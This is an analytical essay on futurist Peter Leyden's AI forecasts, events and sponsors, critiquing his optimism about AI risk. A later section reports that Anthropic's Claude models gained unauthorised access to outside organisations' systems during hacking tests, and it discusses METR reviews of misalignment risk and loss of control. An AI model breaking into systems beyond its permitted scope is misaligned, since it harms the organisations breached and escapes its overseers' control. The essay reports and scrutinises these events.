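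Events are the firm's third source of income. In 2023 it held three evenings on generative AI at Shack15, a private club in San Francisco's Ferry Building. About 250 invited guests heard a dozen five-minute talks, asked questions and stayed for a party. Leyden then wrote an essay on each evening and published it online for free. The essays and videos bring in little money directly, but they advertise the firm's talks and advice. Reinvent Futures' *Convening Remarkable Innovators* also offers smaller events made to order, including private dinners and roundtables for about a dozen people from one industry, although Leyden had earlier complained about closed doors.

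Leyden ends his essay *The Actual Risks of Generative AI* by thanking four sponsors: Autodesk, the consulting firm Slalom, Capgemini and the law firm White & Case. Autodesk had been his client, and Capgemini had employed Boggio and paid for What's Now San Francisco. In *Our 2023 Season*, Reinvent Futures asked for 2024 sponsors that would bring "not only their resources but their networks", so sponsors help to bring in attendees as well as pay for the events.

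### Who is in the room

Leyden offers breadth and access. Few people could have put Facebook's privacy chief in front of Democratic campaign staff in 2007, or persuaded California's treasurer to tell 250 technologists in 2023 that she knew very little about generative AI. Busy people come to his events because other interesting people will be there. He also publishes much of what they say, attributed by name, which is more than most consultants do, and readers can check his summaries against the recordings.

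His firm justifies the method with a saying he credits to Kevin Kelly, "No one is as smart as everyone." The saying has some mathematical support. If 250 people estimate something and their mistakes are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be about sixteen times closer to the truth than one person's guess. But averaging doesn't reduce a mistake they all share. Leyden's guests are far from "everyone", since he invited them from the Bay Area's technology business and they chose to spend an evening on the subject, so they will share quite a few mistakes.

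The firm's questions can also bias the answers. For 2024 it chose "Are we thinking big enough?" as its theme and planned to ask how AI could "supercharge great progress" in one field after another. A doctor who thinks AI will do little for patients, or a union official who expects it to cut wages, would have to reject the question's premise before answering. The 2023 evening on risks was fairer, and speakers there disagreed openly about whether AI could lead to human extinction.

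Even so, that evening shows why the sponsors matter. One speaker was Earl Comstock, senior policy counsel at White & Case, who had worked for Congress on the 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. He recommended the same light touch for AI. Leyden agreed, writing in his essay that the national government should protect developers of AI's positive uses from liability. Comstock was well qualified to speak, and nothing suggests that his firm bought him the slot. Leyden names Comstock's employer and, much further down, thanks White & Case for its support, but he never connects the two. A lawyer for people harmed by AI would have given the audience a different view of liability, and the essay quotes nobody in that position.

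## How Leyden came to write about AI and the next 25 years

Leyden returned to forecasting in 2022, when the online magazine Big Think commissioned him to write the main article for an issue on progress. It also hired the artist who had illustrated "The Long Boom". According to Leyden's page for the book, the article, "The Great Progression", came out two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. He argued that AI, clean energy and bioengineering were maturing together and would bring a second long boom between 2025 and 2050. He deserves some credit for naming AI before ChatGPT, but not much, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had been writing passable prose since 2020 and most people in Silicon Valley would have included AI in a list of three such technologies.

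Leyden calls AI, clean energy and bioengineering general-purpose technologies, meaning that each changes most parts of an economy, as electricity did. Economists usually add that such a technology keeps improving for decades and that its users invent new things with it. AI fits this description well. Clean energy fits less well because a solar panel supplies the same current as a coal plant, so a factory owner who switches has little reason to change anything else unless power becomes much cheaper. Bioengineering could reach most industries, but so far its effects have been largest in medicine and farming.

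He also calls the article a "positive reframe", by which he means describing present troubles as the early stage of a better period. This can help, because news reports focus on what is going wrong, and people who see only collapse may stop trying to fix anything. But a positive reframe can accommodate any bad news. If old institutions fail, they make room for new ones, and if they recover, that also counts as progress. Readers need early signs of the kind scenario planners choose to tell reinvention from ordinary decline.

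### Six evenings in San Francisco

ChatGPT made AI the centre of Leyden's work. Reinvent Futures' *Convening His Extraordinary Network as The AI Age Begins* lists six evenings he hosted in 2023 and 2024, each built around one question. The 2023 evenings covered how much generative AI mattered, what good it could do and what the real risks were. For 2024 he renamed the series The AI Age Begins and turned to techno-optimism, climate and biology. About 300 people came to the techno-optimism evening.

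The climate evening was gloomier. Most guests wanted to make full use of AI but did not think it would offset the world's setbacks elsewhere. In Leyden's story, AI and clean energy speed each other up, so this was a significant doubt from a friendly audience.

### The July 2023 evening on risks

At the July 2023 event, the speakers discussed what could go wrong with AI. In his essay about it, Leyden began with human extinction and two speakers who had different views on it, Jerry Kaplan and De Kai. Kaplan had co-founded Teknowledge, one of Silicon Valley's first AI companies, in 1981. De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation, had served on Google's first AI ethics council.

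Kaplan said that generative AI already was, or was about to become, artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can handle almost any mental task. In the longer quotations that Leyden published separately, Kaplan called it perhaps the most important human invention ever, because it was "a tool that can use tools". He dismissed the fear of machines taking control as "nonsense", saying that these systems had no desires or intentions of their own and never would.

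De Kai worried about how people would use AI. Only a handful of rich states had held weapons of mass destruction, but he thought AI would soon let a terrorist or an angry individual print fleets of face-recognising drones and arm them with engineered diseases. One assassination had set off the First World War, and he called it "a terrible bet" that nobody would use such weapons. He thought despair, fear and polarisation would push someone to do it, and he expected AI to make people more fearful and divided. Chatbots answer in fluent paragraphs, which people trust more than they should, and people cannot see what the answers leave out.

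Kaplan and De Kai could both be right, since Kaplan was talking about machines' motives and De Kai about how people use machines. De Kai disagreed more directly that evening with Brian Behlendorf, a veteran of open-source software. Behlendorf said that AI was not comparable to nuclear or biological weapons, and that the way to deal with its harms was to "equalize access" to it. If De Kai is right about the angry individual, equal access is part of the danger. Leyden reports both views sympathetically, without contrasting them.

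The evening ended with a show of hands. Leyden published no count, only what he called a quick and subjective reading. By his estimate, security attacks concerned the most people, and the kind of extinction De Kai described frightened them most. More than half the room saw misinformation as a problem, while only a few people worried about AI taking control. Leyden then gave his own views, which differed from the room's mainly on jobs.

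| Risk | Leyden's verdict in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| False answers and bias | Further training will largely fix them within a few years |
| Privacy and copyright | Governments will need to write new rules through the 2020s |
| Misinformation and harm to democracy | More of what social media had already caused; societies are making progress |
| Job losses and inequality | Will "really bite first" and be among the hardest problems of the decade |
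| Security attacks and misuse | Serious; governments and the military will work on them early |
| AI taking control | Decades away, if it ever comes |

Leyden expected AI to bring a painful transition for workers, followed by more and better jobs. His example was farming, which employed 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and about 1 per cent in 2023, when unemployment was at a fifty-year low. The example shows that an economy can absorb a huge change over a century, but it is less reassuring about AI, which Leyden expects to spread much faster.

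### The argument from fire

Leyden opens and closes the essay with an argument from history:

1. Fire, electricity and the internet all brought risks.
2. People learned to manage those risks.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. So people will manage the risks of AI.

Leyden makes the dangers of fire and electricity look small. He imagines an early opponent of fire who has burned a hand and fears for a thatched hut, and an opponent of electricity who worries about linemen and a child with a fork. But fire destroyed most of the City of London in 1666 and left about a third of Chicago's people homeless in 1871.

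The claim that people learned to manage these risks is partly true. Leyden mentions building codes and safety inspections. In the 1890s American fire insurers also funded a laboratory to test electrical equipment, because they were paying for the fires and so had a good reason to press for safer wiring. The liability shield Leyden favours for AI developers would remove much of that pressure.

His list also leaves out technologies whose risks people have failed to manage. He counts carbon energy among the great inventions of the Enlightenment, yet more than two centuries later its main side effect, climate change, is still getting worse. Daniel Erasmus, one of his speakers that evening, said climate change was a more serious threat to human existence than anything the others had discussed. Learning from mistakes also requires survivors, such as the neighbours who write a building code after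 a house fire, so it cannot work for a disaster that kills everyone, which was the risk that most frightened people in the room.

Leyden's argument is weakest where he compares AI with older tools. He puts AI "in a different league" when describing its promise, because it can act in the world and use other tools, but groups it with fire and electricity when discussing its risks. The ability to act also makes AI dangerous in a new way.

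Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. They also ran without the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026 and found the fourth, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

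The models were working on a hacking exercise, not seeking power, and they were online because of an error they didn't make. But nobody at Anthropic intended the break-ins, and for months nobody there knew about one of them. Unlike a live wire, which can kill someone who touches it, the models looked for ways into other systems.

Kaplan now makes a similar distinction himself. In an interview that October with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he still called a machine uprising "complete and absolute nonsense". He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but treated AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as another matter.

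### "Decades", three years later

Leyden wrote in 2023 that people would have decades to work out how to deal with AI taking control, and need not "waste many brain cells" on it yet. Many technologists thought the same. Reviews published in the autumn of 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, make that view harder to defend.

Anthropic had reported that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They put less weight on safeguards or training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review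 was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

AI's limited ability is a poor reason for calm when that ability is growing fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

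Models were weaker at work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That gap is some comfort, since an AI system trying to escape human control would need judgment as well as coding skill.

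AI that speeds up AI research could narrow the gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for this danger.

In 2026, METR considered the risk low for the time being, mainly because the models lacked the skill. That doesn't support a forecast that the danger is decades away. Some people who build the models are much more worried. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's estimate in September 2026. The estimate is a personal guess, but a researcher who holds it would be unlikely to agree that the subject can wait.

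### Every 80 years

In 2025 Leyden began to place AI in a longer history. He says America reinvents itself about every 80 years: at its founding, after the Civil War in 1865, after the Second World War in 1945, and again from 2025. Each time, new general-purpose technologies help drive a burst of growth and reform. A video of the argument drew more than 2.5 million views in its first six weeks.

The intervals are neat partly because Leyden chose the dates. HarperCollins' description of his book has the founding start "around 1785", exactly 80 years before 1865. Counting from the Declaration of Independence in 1776 gives 89 years, and counting from 1789, when the Constitution took effect, gives 76. Three past cases also provide only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle. The scheme leaves out the New Deal of the 1930s and the Progressive Era around 1900, both times of major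 reform, although Leyden compared the present to the Progressive Era in a November 2025 essay called "A New Progressive Era Is Emerging".

In Leyden's cycle, Donald Trump is useful as a wrecking ball that clears away old systems so that others can build. On the podcast Keen On America, Leyden argued that Trump was destroying the Republican brand and would unintentionally hand Democrats a long-term majority. The host hoped this was true but asked about China, and whether anyone could trust Silicon Valley's tech titans to restore the country.

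Leyden's other comparison is with the Enlightenment, which he dates from about 1680 to 1800. He credits it with six inventions: mechanical engines, carbon energy, industrial production, financial capitalism, representative democracy and the nation state. The first three have clear modern counterparts in AI, clean power and synthetic biology. Successors to capitalism, democracy and the nation state are harder to identify, and Leyden mostly leaves them to the second half of the century.

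### Looking back from 2050

In *The World of 2050* (May 2026), Leyden wrote as an American woman born in 2000 who looks back at 50. He invited readers to see how much better life could get "if we ignore the doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster.

In the first decade he describes, AI hits educated office workers first. Jobs become central to politics because the upper middle class and its children feel the strain. People on both left and right try to stop AI. The narrator says they slowed progress, and that inaccuracies and self-interested bad actors caused much of their fear. Still, the benefits win over most Americans. Most companies find new work for their staff instead of firing them, and AI start-ups hire many of the young.

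By 2050 some people work only 20 hours a week. The federal deficit is gone, every student has an AI tutor, and medicine can prevent, manage or cure almost every disease. A public reckoning has forced billionaires to pay far more in tax and accept strict limits on their political influence. Wages have risen relative to profits, and more people own shares in the big technology companies.

Leyden takes distribution more seriously here than he and Schwartz did in 1997, when they expected that richer people would simply become more generous. But he describes the result of the reckoning and says little about how anyone would achieve it. The people who would lose money have great influence over the laws that would take it. One reader commented that the passage made her laugh.

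He is also too confident about speed. He says AI spread unusually fast because its infrastructure already existed, while electricity's had to be built. But missing power lines were only part of electricity's delay. American factories had electric motors for decades before productivity jumped in the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Companies that adopt AI face a similar reorganisation. Leyden does say that growth stays below the most optimistic projections, but this time he gives no rate to check.

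Leyden's forecast for China has also changed. In October 2025 he expected AI surveillance to help keep the Communist Party in power for 25 years. Seven months later, he forecast that affluent young Chinese would force the Party to loosen its control by 2050. The two forecasts are compatible, but the later one revives the hope in "The Long Boom" that growth would make China freer, which had already failed once.

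The biggest gap in Leyden's story is its treatment of danger. He never mentions loss of control, either as a threat that people overcame or as one that proved imaginary. Nor does anyone in the story use AI to build a terrible weapon, although Leyden said in 2023 that he shared De Kai's fears. Even without dwelling on disasters, a story about a good outcome needs to explain how people avoided the ones its author once considered serious.

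### Danaylov's objections

Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast under the name Socrates, challenged Leyden in an interview published on 1 May 2026. Danaylov writes that Leyden "pushed back harder" and had answers to all three of his objections, but he doesn't repeat those answers, which are in the recording. Leyden's essays suggest how strong his position is on each objection.

Danaylov's most serious objection was that every earlier American reinvention had involved bloodshed. The Civil War killed at least 620,000 people, and the Second World War killed tens of millions around the world. The years 1865 and 1945 stand out in Leyden's cycle because those wars ended then, but no such war ended in 2025. Either the worst is still to come or this reinvention differs from the others in a way that weakens the pattern. Leyden's 2050 essay includes political conflict and economic strain but no war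 on that scale.

Danaylov also drew on the historian Ada Palmer's *Inventing the Renaissance* to question the idea of golden ages. He argued that real breakthroughs build on past institutions rather than replace them. Leyden often describes an old world dying while a new one is born, but his picture of 2050 fits Danaylov's view better, since in it most people in the West still live with capitalism, liberal democracy and nation states.

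The third objection was that Denmark and Norway, which were early to put digital devices in classrooms, are now taking them out. This is weaker evidence against Leyden, because a good AI tutor might succeed where a tablet full of distractions failed. But it is a reason to want trials before accepting Leyden's claim that a tutor for every child will improve results for everyone, and most of all for poor children.

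Danaylov was moved but not convinced. He thought the harder problem was whether people had the wisdom to use such powerful technology without destroying themselves.

### The book

Leyden finalised his contract with HarperCollins in July 2025 and had nine months to write the book. The advance helped pay for the trip to China that autumn. He told Danaylov that he wrote the book with AI, which made him two to three times more productive.

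HarperCollins first planned to publish the book in January 2027, at the start of the 2028 presidential campaign. It has since postponed publication to 6 April 2027, according to HarperCollins data from 5 November 2026 reproduced by the wholesaler Bulk Bookstore. The hardback has 384 pages and the subtitle *How a Tech-Positive Majority Will Reinvent America and Build a World of Abundance*.

In its description of the book, the publisher says that America reinvents itself "almost like clockwork" and that abundance is "our choice", two claims that are hard to reconcile. It promises growth well above historical norms and possible tenfold improvements in education, healthcare and government. It also presents the book as an antidote to "doom and gloom", listing rogue AI first among its examples. Leyden was due to deliver the manuscript in April 2026, three months before Anthropic disclosed the first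 of its models' break-ins, so he could have covered them only if he missed the deadline or revised the text afterwards.
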